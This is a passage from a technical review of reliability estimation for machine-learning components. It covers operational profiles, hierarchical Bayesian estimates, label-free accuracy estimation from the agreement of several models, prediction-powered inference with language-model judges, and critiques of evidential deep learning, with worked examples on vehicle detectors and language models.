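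2. They estimate Opᵢ with a kernel density estimate, which places a small smooth hump on every collected data point and averages the humps. Cells near many data points get a high probability.
3. They draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the network gets wrong. A cell with labelled data takes its correct label from them. A cell without data takes the label that the network itself predicts most often there. A cell with conflicting labels counts as failing on every input.
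4. They add up the products and combine the variances of all the estimates, assuming that these are independent of each other.

Local robustness, the network's ability to give the right answer despite small changes to an input, thus becomes part of a failure probability. In the example, the unweighted average failure rate over all cells is 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the profile raises it to 0.49%, because the mistakes cluster near the boundary between the classes, where most inputs fall.

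But the same network got 1.8% of its test points wrong. If the test points come from the operational profile, as the method assumes for its data, this error rate estimates the same λ, and the cell-based figure is almost four times too low. One likely cause is that the method uses the network's own majority vote as the correct label in an empty cell, so a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell gets a perfect score there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label more inputs in that case.

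The stated confidence bound is also hard to accept. The results give a variance of 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.2 percentage points. The formula for the 97.5% upper bound adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which would give about 0.9%. The reported bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, which matches adding 1.96 times the variance instead.

### The underwater vehicle

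There are far too many possible photographs to divide into a grid of cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and can reconstruct an approximate image from them. They estimate the profile in the compressed space, place a cell around the reconstruction of each collected image, and test a random sample of these cells.

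Their main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank. Its detector must recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. Before estimating how often the detector misclassifies these objects, the team drew part of a fault tree showing how a misclassification could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment.

The autoencoder reduced each image from 196,608 numbers to eight. As the team sampled more cells, it compared an ordinary detector with one that had undergone adversarial training, which adds small changes to the training data that are chosen to cause mistakes. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability. Weighting the cells made little difference because the profile was fairly flat.

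Adversarial training did less well in a second study, which used a real wheeled robot and five traffic signs. It reduced the detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss of accuracy may cancel the gain in robustness.

The underwater study shows that engineers can carry out the whole procedure on images, but it does not show that the resulting estimates are accurate. Testing their accuracy would require comparing them with the failure rate over many new missions. The study also covers only classification, not whether the detector locates objects correctly, detects them in time or tracks them.

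### Estimating the operational profile

Both methods require knowing how often each condition or cell occurs. This is usually easier to learn than the failure probabilities, because it doesn't require checking outputs against correct answers. For example, a delivery company can record how often its vans drive in fog without checking any detections.

Training data are a poor substitute for such records. Dong and colleagues note that developers often collect balanced data so that a network performs well on every kind of input, even rare ones. Engineers can correct the proportions with expert knowledge, records from similar products or simulated data. They can also update the profile during operation, using a detector to catch sudden changes.

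In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimate the profile from a usage log without choosing a base rate for each condition. If m of M logged demands belong to a condition and the prior weight is s, the condition's expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). The lower bound applies when the prior gives that condition none of its weight, and the upper bound when it gives it all. With 10 foggy trips in a log of 500 and s = 2, the interval is 2.0% to 2.4%.

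This interval shows only how much the estimate varies with the choice of prior. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for the share of foggy trips is about 1.1% to 3.6%, because there were only ten foggy trips. Engineers who report only the narrower interval would greatly overstate how well they know the profile.

Engineers who know the profile don't have to test in the same proportions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes importance sampling, in which testers try failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and then reweight the results. *DeepSample* (2024) covers related techniques for neural networks, including stratified sampling and methods that use the results so far to choose the next test inputs from groups.

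For example, suppose fog makes up 1% of encounters and there is money to label 1,000 encounters. Sampling in proportion gives 10 encounters in fog. Labeling 200 in fog and 800 elsewhere gives 20 times as much data on fog and makes the estimate for the other conditions only about 11% less precise. The overall estimate remains unbiased as long as fog is given a weight of 1%.

### Borrowing strength from other conditions

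Some conditions will have little test data however engineers plan the tests. A hierarchical model estimates reliability under all conditions together, so data from other conditions inform the estimates for the sparse ones. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to tasks instead of weather. Within a domain such as coding, results in one subdomain, such as Python, affect the estimate for another, such as C++. Separate domains, such as coding and law, remain independent.

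The model assumes that the success probabilities of the subdomains in a domain come from a shared Beta distribution with mean μ and strength ν. For given values of μ and ν, the estimate for a subdomain with c successes in n tasks is

(c + μ·ν)/(n + ν)

This is the familiar formula with μ as the base rate and ν as the prior weight, except that the model estimates both from all the subdomains in the domain. If the subdomains have similar results, ν becomes large and pulls their estimates together. If their results differ widely, ν stays small and each subdomain's estimate depends mostly on its own data.

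The pedestrian data show how this can affect the estimate for a bad condition. Suppose the model estimates μ as 0.65 from the other conditions.

| Strength ν | Rain, night (218 of 375 found) | Fog, dawn or dusk (5 of 22 found) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The rainy-night estimate hardly changes because it has enough data of its own. In fog, with ν = 100, 5 detections among 22 people give an expected recall of 57%, with a 95% range of about 49% to 66%. This does not overlap the range from the fog data alone, 10% to 44%. The model obscures the poor recall in fog because it treats fog as just another condition, and the many similar results from other conditions outweigh 22 observations.

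Borrowing makes sense when engineers have no reason to expect one condition to be worse than the others. They do have reason to expect fog to be worse, so they should group foggy conditions separately or give them a lower μ. They should also compare each condition's counts with what the model predicts from the other conditions. But if a sparse condition has no observed failures, this check may reveal nothing.

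With no failures in any condition, the data contain almost no information about ν. For the lidar's eight conditions, a very large ν gives each the pooled estimate of 0.5%, while eight separate uniform priors give 3.7%. The assessor's prior for ν determines where the estimate falls between these two values. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore vary the settings of the priors for μ and ν over ranges and report the lowest and highest results, which they call an envelope.

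Borrowing can also make a condition look worse. Tunctürk and colleagues tested three models that read official web pages about chemicals and extract the hazard statements. They ran each model ten times on each of nine substances, which they divided into two with a single hazard statement and seven with more.

| Model | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Envelope for failure probability, one statement |
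|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.1% to 7.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.2% to 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.2% to 13.7% |

No model failed on the substances with one statement, but the upper ends of the envelopes differ because of failures on the other substances. Letting those failures raise the upper end may be too cautious for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, since in every failure it left out one statement from a list. But the evidence for the one-statement condition comes from only two substances, so a low upper limit would be hard to defend.

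Treating ten runs on one substance as ten independent trials also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the upper end of GPT-5-mini's overall envelope rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

### The same component under a different profile

Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of requests concern substances with one hazard statement. With that profile, the envelope for Qwen2.5-VL-3B's overall failure probability is 34% to 38%. If 80% of a user's requests were of this kind, the same results would give 9% to 20%. If the share were known only to lie between 5% and 35%, the envelope would be 28% to 42%, so for this model uncertainty about usage would matter more than the choice of prior.

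Zhao argues that a reliability claim must name the users and conditions it covers. How often a fault causes failures depends on how people use the product. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

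The vehicle's camera detector has estimated failure probabilities of 0.1% by day and 5.8% at night. With 5% of encounters at night, the overall failure probability is 0.39%. If the vehicle moves to a winter delivery route where half the encounters are at night, this rises to 2.9% with the same detector. Engineers can calculate the new figure without another test, but it depends almost entirely on the data from 50 night encounters and could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 6.8%.

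An untested condition can have an even larger effect. Suppose 1% of encounters on a new route happen in snow, where nobody has tested the camera. With a base rate of 0.5, snow alone adds 0.5 percentage points to the total, more than the original 0.39%.

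## Estimating reliability when the correct answers are unknown

Every estimate so far has needed someone to check the component's outputs. Cars in normal use record far more encounters than people could label, and *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) lists reference data among the parts of perception testing that still lack a sufficient solution. If several components do the same task, however, engineers can compare their outputs. When two components give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong.

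### Accuracy from agreement

In 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several clinicians from their answers about the same patients, without knowing the true answers. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's answer for each patient. It estimates each clinician's error rates against that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, point out that this procedure guarantees only a local optimum, so a bad first guess can lead to bad estimates.

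For three components and two equally common answers, a short formula does the same job. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the accuracies of the components, that is, one minus their failure probabilities. Assume that each component errs equally often on both answers and that their errors are independent. Components 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement₁₂ = p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a quantity that splits into two factors:

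c₁₂ = 2·agreement₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give c₁₃ and c₂₃ in the same way. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ removes components 2 and 3:

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂·c₁₃/c₂₃

Suppose the three language models in the question-answering service answer yes-or-no questions, and every pair agrees on 82% of them. Then each c is 0.64, 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, and each model has an accuracy of 0.90. The formula also works when the models differ in accuracy. If models 1 and 2 agree on 86% of questions, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%, their accuracies are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80.

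If the assumptions hold, unlabelled questions are nearly as informative as labelled ones. For three models that are each 90% accurate, 1,000 unlabelled questions give about as precise an estimate of each model's accuracy as 700 labelled ones.

The formula needs at least three components. Two models that agree on 82% of questions could both be right 90% of the time, or one could be perfect and the other right 82% of the time. The formula also fails if component 2 or 3 is at chance, because c₂₃ is then zero.

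Even with three good components, the square root has two solutions. Any two models agree 82% of the time whether each is right on 90% of questions or only 10%. Choosing between the solutions requires assuming that most of the components are better than chance. This assumption is usually safe for detectors, but it can fail on trick questions that lead most models to the same wrong answer.

### What shared errors do to the estimate

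The independence assumption is much more fragile. Suppose three models each have an accuracy of 0.80 and every pair has an error correlation (the correlation between their failure indicators) of 0.4. Both models in a pair are right on 70.4% of questions and both are wrong on 10.4%, so they agree on about 81%. The formula then gives an accuracy of 0.89, which implies a failure probability of 11% when the true one is 20%. Using more questions won't correct this error. Three identical models always agree, so the formula gives them an accuracy of 1 whatever their true accuracy.

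When failures are rare, the formula's estimate of component 1's failure probability is close to the share of demands on which component 1 disagrees with the other two. If components 2 and 3 fail together while component 1 is right, the formula counts a failure against component 1. If all three fail together, it counts no failure.

This is a serious problem for redundant systems. Suppose three detectors each miss 0.5% of pedestrians, with an error correlation of 0.1 between each pair. For simplicity, this example covers only encounters with pedestrians. The formula estimates each detector's miss probability at 0.45%, which is close to the truth. An engineer who then assumed independence would expect two given detectors to miss the same pedestrian in about 20 encounters per million, but the true figure is about 520.

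Errors can also be correlated just because some demands are harder than others. For example, suppose two detectors each fail on 1% of encounters in clear weather and 30% in fog, and their failures are independent within each kind of weather. If 10% of encounters are in fog, the correlation between their errors across all encounters is 0.20. Engineers can avoid this problem by applying the formula to each operating condition separately, if they know which conditions matter.

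### The spectral method

With ten components, an engineer could calculate each component's accuracy from 36 different triples and would get 36 slightly different estimates. Jaffe and colleagues use all pairs of components at once. They also drop the assumption that a component errs equally often whichever answer is correct, which rarely holds for detectors. A camera detector may miss one pedestrian in ten but report a pedestrian in only one of 100 empty scenes.

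They write each classifier's output as 1 or −1. A classifier's sensitivity ψ is the share of positive cases that it gets right, its specificity is the share of negative cases that it gets right, and its balanced accuracy π is the average of the two. If two classifiers' errors are independent within each class, the covariance of their outputs is

cov(i, j) = (1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)

Here b is the class imbalance, the share of positive cases minus the share of negative ones. Apart from the diagonal, the covariance matrix is therefore a table of products vᵢ·vⱼ, with one number v = √(1 − b²)·(2π − 1) for each classifier. The method is called spectral because it finds these numbers from the matrix's leading eigenvector. The sensitivity then follows from v and the classifier's average output μ:

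ψ = ½·(1 + μ + v·√((1 − b)/(1 + b)))

A similar formula gives the specificity. Suppose a pedestrian is present in 10% of scenes, so b is −0.8, and the camera has the error rates above. Its average output is then −0.802 and v is 0.534. With these values, the sensitivity formula gives the correct value, 0.90.

The result depends strongly on b. If the engineers wrongly believed that 12% of scenes contained a pedestrian, they would calculate a sensitivity of 0.82 from the same data. In some applications b is known, for example from the prevalence of a disease. Otherwise, Jaffe and colleagues estimate it from the joint covariance of three classifiers at a time, or try many values of b and keep the one that makes the observed outputs most likely. Under independence, the error of the covariance estimate shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demands, the same rate as when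 labels are available.

In one experiment on real data, ten classifiers, each trained on its own random set of 200 recordings, distinguished gamma rays from background events in 19,000 recordings. Weighting their votes by the estimated sensitivities and specificities gave clearly better predictions than a majority vote, and about 2% better balanced accuracy than an earlier spectral method. This shows that the estimates are good enough for weighting votes, but it is a weaker test than comparing each estimate with the true error rate.

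With more than two classes, comparing classifiers two at a time can show how often each one is right on each class, but Jaffe and colleagues prove that such comparisons cannot in general show which wrong class a classifier chooses. For a traffic-light classifier, engineers would learn how often it misreads a red light but not how often it reads red as green. To learn how often it makes each specific error, they would need to compare three or more classifiers at a time.

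### Detecting dependence without labels

If there are at least four classifiers, the covariances can reveal some kinds of dependence. When all errors are independent, every covariance is a product of two numbers, so

cov(1, 2)·cov(3, 4) = cov(1, 4)·cov(3, 2)

If four models each have an accuracy of 0.80 on balanced questions and their errors are independent, each covariance is 0.36 and both sides equal 0.13. If models 1 and 2 instead have an error correlation of 0.4, their covariance rises to 0.62 and the left side to 0.22. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) adds up the differences between the two sides for each pair of classifiers, over all choices of the other two. A high total suggests that the pair shares errors.

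One model divides the classifiers into groups. Each group has a hidden "teacher" that is sometimes wrong, and each classifier imperfectly copies its group's teacher. Finding the best grouping exactly is computationally infeasible in general, so the method groups classifiers with high mutual scores. It then estimates error rates in two steps, first treating each teacher's answers as the truth within its group, then treating the teachers as independent classifiers.

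Jaffe and colleagues tested this on about 100 classifiers that laboratories around the world had submitted to a public competition to find cancer mutations in DNA. The table gives the balanced error (the average of the error rates on the two classes) for three datasets with known answers.

| Dataset | Best single classifier | Majority vote | Independence assumed | Groups modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
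| S1 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| S2 | 1.8% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| S3 | 2.5% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Modelling the groups helped on all three datasets, although the best single classifier still did better on S2. A version of the vote that used every classifier's true error rates but assumed independence had the same errors as in the fourth column. The remaining loss therefore seems to come from counting similar votes as separate evidence, and better accuracy estimates would not have removed it.

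In simulations with 20 classifiers, the method came close to the best possible result when no more than six of them shared a teacher. When larger groups shared a teacher, it began to misidentify the structure.

If all the classifiers share one teacher, the method cannot detect the dependence. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that a single group fits the data as well as full independence does. For example, any two of the three models with an accuracy of 0.80 and an error correlation of 0.4 behave exactly like students who each reproduce 89% of the answers of a teacher whose accuracy is 0.88. The formula's 0.89 correctly measures how often they copy the teacher, but nothing in their outputs distinguishes the teacher's answers from the correct ones. Language models that learned the same misconception from the same web pages would have the same problem.

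### Sensors without a reference truth

Berk and colleagues applied the idea to cars in a project between the Technical University of Munich and Audi. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) considers a limited area around the car at successive moments. The area either contains an object or doesn't, and each sensor either reports one or doesn't, so n sensors can produce 2ⁿ combinations of reports. A statistical model gives the probability of each combination from how often an object is present, how often each sensor detects a real object, how often it reports a nonexistent one, and how the sensors' errors depend on each other. Bayesian estimation then estimates these quantities from the recorded combinations.

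The method therefore replaces the assumption of independence with the assumption that the chosen model of dependence is adequate. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (2019), the same group showed with synthetic data that the method recovers the correct reliabilities when the model is adequate. They call checking the model's adequacy without a reference truth the main challenge.

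Data from only a few sensors provide little information about whether their errors are dependent. Three sensors produce eight combinations of readings, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. A model with independent errors already needs seven parameters: one for how often objects are present, three detection rates and three false-alarm rates. Any estimate of dependence must then come from prior assumptions. Five sensors supply 31 independent numbers for 11 such parameters, which leaves room to model dependence, though a fault that affects every sensor equally can still look like an accurate reading of the scene.

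*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on real recordings from five sensors with overlapping views. The estimates were of the same order of magnitude as a reference made from high-resolution lidar and human labels, but did not match it exactly. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a sensor that misses one object in 100 from one that misses one in 10,000, but they can't show that a sensor meets a specific target, because they can still be several times too low.

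*Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) later tested the method on driving data released by Waymo. The estimates were close in some cases but were not robust to changes in the method's parameters. Without labels, an engineer would have no obvious way to tell which settings gave the close estimates.

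### Checking a single component

An engineer with only one component can estimate its accuracy by training a second model and counting how often the two disagree. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) explains that this overestimates accuracy when the two models make similar mistakes, which is likely because they learn from the same training data.

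One method trains several check models to disagree with the component where it is probably wrong. It marks every input on which the check models mostly disagree with the component, gives these inputs new provisional labels, and trains the next set of check models partly on them. After several rounds, the share of unmarked inputs is the estimated accuracy. On iWildCam, a wildlife photo dataset, one version reduced the estimation error by at least 70% compared with existing methods.

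Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate if the check models are mostly right where the component is right and, where it is wrong, either are right or disagree with one another. The second half of this condition replaces the assumption of independence. It is plausible for an object absent from every model's training data, since the models' predictions may differ. It fails if all of them classify a person in a wheelchair as a bicycle with high confidence.

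Known group sizes can also expose errors. If a photo archive contains exactly 20 pictures of each person and a system assigns 23 pictures to one person, at least three of them must be wrong. Haber and Wexler (2023), in *Unsupervised Estimation of Ensemble Accuracy*, use this idea to construct a measure of an ensemble's mistakes. To argue that the measure rises with the number of mistakes, they assume that a misclassified picture is equally likely to land in any wrong class, but real systems tend to confuse people who look alike.

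### Correcting many predictions with a few labels

All these methods rely on an assumption about shared errors that unlabelled data cannot fully test. A small random sample of labels makes this assumption unnecessary. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues described a general way to combine labelled and unlabelled data in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

Suppose a language model acts as a judge and decides whether each of the service's answers is wrong. It checks 10,000 answers and marks 11% as wrong. People check another 200 answers, chosen at random, and the judge checks these too. People find 30 wrong answers, but the judge marks only 24, having missed ten and wrongly flagged four. The judge's rate is therefore 3 percentage points too low in this sample, and the corrected estimate is 11% + 3% = 14%. In general,

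estimate = (judge's failure rate on the unlabelled data) + (average of true result − judge's result on the labelled data)

where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. Any bias in the judge appears in both terms and cancels on average, whatever its cause. The variance of the estimate is

Var(J)/N + Var(Y − J)/n

where J is the judge's result, Y the true result, N the number of unlabelled answers and n the number of labelled ones. When N is large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. If the judge is usually right, Y − J is mostly zero and its variance is small.

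| Data used | Estimated failure probability | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 11% | 10.4% to 11.6% |
| People alone, 200 answers | 15% | 10.1% to 19.9% |
| Both | 14% | 10.3% to 17.7% |

The judge's own range is very narrow, but it does not account for the judge's bias. The combined range is as narrow as one from about 360 human-checked answers. This works only if the labelled answers come from the same operational profile as the others. Engineers who label only the answers that users complained about would add a new bias.

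The method helps much less when failures are very rare. If people and the judge agreed on all 200 answers, the formula would give the correction a variance of zero, but by the zero-failure bound the judge could still be missing failures on up to 1.5% of all answers. Showing that it misses failures on fewer than one in 1,000 answers would take about 3,000 labelled answers without a missed failure, as many as testing the component directly would take.

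### Language-model judges that are no better than the model they grade

Developers often have to evaluate a new model with judges no more capable than the model. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no method of correcting the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model and a judge each answer yes-or-no questions, and the judge marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ. If they are equally accurate, a disagreement is as likely to be the judge's mistake as the model's. With the best possible weighting and unlimited unlabelled data, the share of labels saved is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If both are 90% accurate and their errors are independent,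 ρ² is 0.39, so 61 labels with the judge give as precise an estimate as 100 without it. At 99% accuracy, the saving is close to the limit of one half. If both are 90% accurate but their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the saving is only 22%.

Engineers could apply the three-component formula to three judges' verdicts without labels, but the earlier problem would return. Judges with the same biases would agree too often, so the formula would overestimate their accuracy. Engineers would do better to use the judges' agreement to decide which answers people should check.

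### When a small labelled sample is worth more

The last column is for three equally good components with the same error correlation between every pair. It gives the number of randomly chosen examples that must be labelled for the typical error of the labelled estimate to equal the bias of a label-free estimate from unlimited data.

| True failure probability | Error correlation | Label-free estimate | Equivalent number of labels |
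|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 10.8% | 19 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 17.4% | 245 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.60% | 610 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.90% | 9,700 |

When failures are rare, it takes roughly 1/(f·r²) labelled examples to match the accuracy of an estimate from unlabelled data, where f is the failure probability and r the error correlation. Few labels are therefore needed for components that fail often and share many errors, as language models may on hard questions. Twenty checked answers can then give a better estimate than a million unchecked ones. For good sensors that work on different physical principles, unlabelled fleet data may give the better estimate of each sensor's failure probability. Such data can also show that one sensor has become worse than the others, or that it does badly in a condition with few labelled examples.

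To choose the right row, the engineers need to know r, which they cannot determine from unlabelled data alone. They can learn most about shared errors by labelling cases where all the components agree. In the first row, the three models agree on 71% of questions. A random 100 of these would contain about 1 to 15 wrong answers on average, depending on how the errors overlap. The label-free estimate, which assumes independent errors, gives only about 0.2.

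The same approach is harder for the vehicle. When every sensor misses a pedestrian, the recording looks like an empty road, and in most recordings that look this way the road really is empty. Engineers would have to label a huge random sample to find a few shared misses, so it makes more sense to start with conditions where they expect the sensors to fail together, such as fog.

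## Uncertainty taken from the network and its training data

Labelling is expensive, so engineers would like to learn about a component's reliability from the component itself. Most neural classifiers already attach a probability to each answer. They compute it with softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. But this probability does not show how much evidence supports it, and networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) gradually rotated an image of a handwritten 1. Between 60 and 100 degrees, a standard network classified it as a 2 with high confidence.

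### Evidential deep learning

Sensoy and colleagues trained networks to output an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. For a problem with K classes, the last layer produces K numbers e₁, …, e_K, none of them negative. Adding one to each gives the parameters αₖ = eₖ + 1 of a Dirichlet distribution, and S is the sum of these parameters. The belief in class k, the uncertainty and the expected probability of class k are then

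bₖ = eₖ/S, u = K/S, p̂ₖ = αₖ/S

These are the usual formulas for an opinion, with equal base rates and a prior weight of K. Suppose a camera detector classifies part of an image as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" and outputs evidence of 18 and 0. The belief in a pedestrian is then 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the expected probability is 0.95. Eighteen successes in 18 tests would give the same values, but here the 18 is an output of the network rather than a count, and its size depends on the training.

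Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss. For each training image, with yₖ = 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss is

Σ (yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + Σ p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/(S + 1)

The first sum is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. Another term, the KL penalty, penalises evidence for the wrong classes. Its weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. The aim is for the network to produce no evidence for an image it cannot classify.

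In tests on handwritten digits, accuracy rose towards 100% as Sensoy and colleagues discarded the more uncertain answers. They also trained networks on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested them on the other five, so every answer was wrong. The evidential network spread its probabilities more evenly over the classes than the other methods did, as desired. On the five familiar classes, its accuracy was 83%, compared with 76% for a standard network and 84% for the best alternatives. These experiments support using the method to rank answers, but they do not compare the evidence with any real number of observations.

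### What determines the amount of evidence

Bengs and colleagues criticised this way of learning uncertainty in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022). *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to click data, cites proofs that the distributions with the lowest evidential loss put all their probability on a single point and so have no epistemic uncertainty.

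The formula above shows why. If an image clearly shows a pedestrian and the network outputs evidence of 18 for a pedestrian and 0 against, the loss is 0.0095. Raising the 18 to 98 reduces the loss to 0.0004 and the uncertainty from 0.10 to 0.02, and the loss keeps falling as the evidence grows. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't apply to evidence for the correct class. The final evidence therefore depends partly on how long training continues.

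For ambiguous images, the KL penalty does limit the evidence. Suppose half the images of some kind are labelled "pedestrian" and half "no pedestrian", and training can set the evidence for them freely. The table shows the values that minimise the average loss.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Evidence for each class | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 0.04 |
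| 0 | no limit | approaches 0 |

This calculation does not use the number of training images, so u is the same for a hundred images as for a hundred million. An analyst who counted labels would have almost no epistemic uncertainty after a hundred million. The method was supposed to distinguish familiar but ambiguous images from those unlike anything in the training data, but at the usual weight of 1 the network would output nearly the same opinion for both.

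A real network uses the same weights for all images, so it can't set the evidence for each kind of image separately, and training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Evidence may therefore still tend to be higher where training images are plentiful, but the loss doesn't make it match their number. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jürgens and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024, that the uncertainty does not necessarily vanish with infinite training data and depends strongly on the settings.

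*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes another problem, which is that the network cannot learn from the examples it is most uncertain about. Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. When the network outputs no evidence for an example, these gradients vanish, so the example does not change the weights.

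### Where the dispute stands

Defenders of the method now make a more modest claim. According to Hayta and colleagues, Shen and colleagues found in 2024 that evidential networks can detect unfamiliar inputs well, even though their uncertainty isn't a Bayesian measure of missing knowledge. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* acknowledges that its training would not in theory converge on the right distribution, and cites an argument for treating the result as a useful heuristic. Its training adds a reward for spreading probability over several hypotheses and stops early, before the distribution collapses to a point. Both measures help in practice, but they make the uncertainty depend even more on the developer's choices.

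Hayta and colleagues prove that when the total evidence is large, the evidential loss is almost equal to an ordinary loss calculated from the predicted probabilities alone. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(S + 1). An ordinary loss stays the same if every α is multiplied by ten, so it provides no information about how much evidence there should be. Hayta and colleagues also show that a standard softmax classifier fits the simplified framework if its exponentiated raw outputs serve as the Dirichlet parameters.

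They compared several networks on recordings of 30 spoken words. They ranked each network's answers by u and, separately, by entropy, which measures how evenly the predicted probabilities are spread, regardless of the amount of evidence. For each ranking, they withheld the most uncertain answers until 99.9% of the rest were correct, then measured the share of all recordings that still received a correct answer.

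| Network | Correct answers left, ranked by entropy | Correct answers left, ranked by u |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88% | 62% |
| Softmax with KL penalty | 85% | 80% |
| Evidential with KL penalty | 82% | 82% |
| Evidential without KL penalty | 76% | 47% |

The standard network did best, using a score that does not involve evidence. Results varied by several percentage points between training runs, so its lead over the second and third rows may be partly due to chance. The effect of the KL penalty on u is much larger. Without the penalty, accuracy before withholding any answers is almost the same, 96.7% instead of 96.9%, but u is far less useful for finding errors.

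All the test recordings came from the same collection as the training data, and Hayta and colleagues leave changed conditions for future work. So as of 2026, neither paper defends u as a measure of how much the network has learned. The remaining dispute is whether u ranks answers better than simpler scores do, and this experiment gives little reason to think it does.

### From one input to the component

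Because u describes how much is known about a single input, even a perfect u would not be a failure probability. For example, with evidence of 500 for each of two classes, u is only 0.002, but either answer has a 50% chance of being wrong.

Engineers also can't get an opinion about the detector by fusing its opinions about individual images. If the detector outputs evidence of 18 for its chosen answer on each of 1,000 images, cumulative fusion gives 18,000 "successes", even if every answer was wrong. Engineers would have to count successes from tests of the detector instead.

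A component's failure probability is its probability of failure on each input, averaged over its operational profile. If the network's probabilities were correct, engineers could calculate this average from unlabelled inputs. But they would first have to check that the probabilities are correct for the inputs met in use, which requires labels.

An assessor can also use the network's uncertainty, u, to define operating conditions. Suppose that u exceeded a preset threshold in 50 of the camera detector's 1,000 encounters, and that both misses were among these 50. The estimated failure probabilities are then 5.8% above the threshold and 0.1% below it, the same as in the earlier split into night and day. These estimates come from counts, so u need not be a valid measure of epistemic uncertainty for this purpose.

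The engineers must choose the threshold before they see the misses, or they could place it so that all the misses fall on one side. They must also repeat the counts after retraining, because retraining changes the scale of u. In the spoken-word experiment, too, the 99.9% comes from checking answers against the correct words. The network's uncertainty only determined which answers to keep.

### Opinions from calibration error

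A network is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers it gives a probability of 90% are right 90% of the time. Engineers usually measure this by sorting predictions into bins of similar probability. The expected calibration error is the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, averaged across bins and weighted by the number of predictions in each. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2024) turn these gaps into an opinion about the whole network in *Quantifying Calibration Error in Neural Networks through Evidence-Based Theory*.

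For each class, they sort all test images into ten bins by the probability that the network gives to that class. If a bin has n images, of which t really belong to the class, and the middle of the bin is the probability c, then

positive evidence = t, negative evidence = |t − n·c|

The method converts the evidence into opinions with a prior weight of 2 and combines all bins by cumulative fusion. It defines "trust" as the belief component of the fused opinion.

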